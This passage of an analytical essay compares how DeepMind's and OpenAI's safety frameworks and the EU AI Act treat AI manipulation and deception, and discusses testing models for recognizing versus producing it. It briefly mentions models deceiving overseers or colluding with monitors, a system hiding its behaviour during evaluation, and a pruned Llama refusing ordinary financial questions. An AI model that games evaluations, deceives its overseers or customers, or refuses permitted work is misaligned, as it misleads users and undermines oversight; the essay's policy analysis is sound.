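Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company introduced in September 2025 and still calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold is in the framework's section on misuse, and the framework treats the risk below it as acceptable. Because the framework defines the capability by its effect on people, a model that often manipulates people unprompted but not very effectively would stay below the threshold, though Google has other safety practices for less severe harms.

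The framework gives propensity more weight in its section on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In presenting Akbulut and colleagues' study, Google DeepMind (2026) also argued that measuring both efficacy and propensity leads to better-targeted protections. In that study, Gemini used manipulative cues much more often when told to but was hardly more effective, so a single measure wouldn't be enough.

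OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria. The company now relies on rules against political manipulation, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures govern conduct and don't set a level of persuasive skill at which the company must act.

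Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that persuasion needs a society-wide response but says this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's previous version tested for capability, with a "Critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

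The framework still covers deception under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category for risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track with thresholds. The category includes a model's ability and propensity to act against its own safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it. So the framework covers a model's capability and propensity to deceive its overseers, but not its capability or propensity to deceive a customer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, emphasizing monitoring, alignment and security.

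Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, looks mainly at behaviour and its effect. According to the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
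4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, a system that manipulates people can break the law even if nobody intended it to, for example because it learned to manipulate from its training data. The ability to manipulate doesn't break the law if the system never uses it, but providers are responsible for not releasing systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people. The guidelines may not count mere hallucination as deception if the company has warned users and taken suitable precautions. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

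These rules leave out a lot, probably including the false deadline for the sofa. Its harm is far too small for either company's framework. It is a deceptive technique under Article 5, and it may well make the customer buy, but buying a sofa a day early is unlikely to count as significant harm. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* does prohibit the false deadline.

None of these rules sets a standard for how well anyone must recognize manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues argue that the AI Act's ban assumes an ability to detect manipulation that nobody has yet. That is true of automatic detection across millions of conversations, but authorities can also act on complaints and investigate one system in depth. Testing is difficult too. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a system learns to recognize an evaluation and hides what it would otherwise do by behaving well until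 the evaluation is over.

### When is it enough to test one side?

Harm comes from production, so a measure that reliably reduces production can be worth having even if it makes recognition slightly worse. Testing both capabilities also costs money, and measuring production properly may require thousands of participants. Some systems don't need both tests. If a company's scam filter can only answer "yes" or "no" and nobody outside the company has access to its weights, any ability it has to write scams does little harm. Similarly, a chatbot that never does moderation work doesn't need to be good at detecting manipulation.

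Developers have reason to test both recognition and production because measures aimed at one have had side effects that were easy to miss. For example, standard benchmarks didn't show that the pruned Llama refused most ordinary questions about financial advice. Side effects also differ between models, as RankAlign's did, so a developer has to test each model separately.

Testing the capability that a safety measure didn't target often takes little work. After a measure against producing manipulation, a developer can have the model label a few thousand messages, counting refusals separately and including honest but urgent messages to check for false alarms. After training a model to recognize manipulation, the developer can count how often it manipulates in simulated negotiations, and reserve studies with human participants for models that manipulate more often than before or whose persuasive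 skill is already a concern. Both tests should be routine for a general-purpose model, because anyone can ask it to label messages or to write them.
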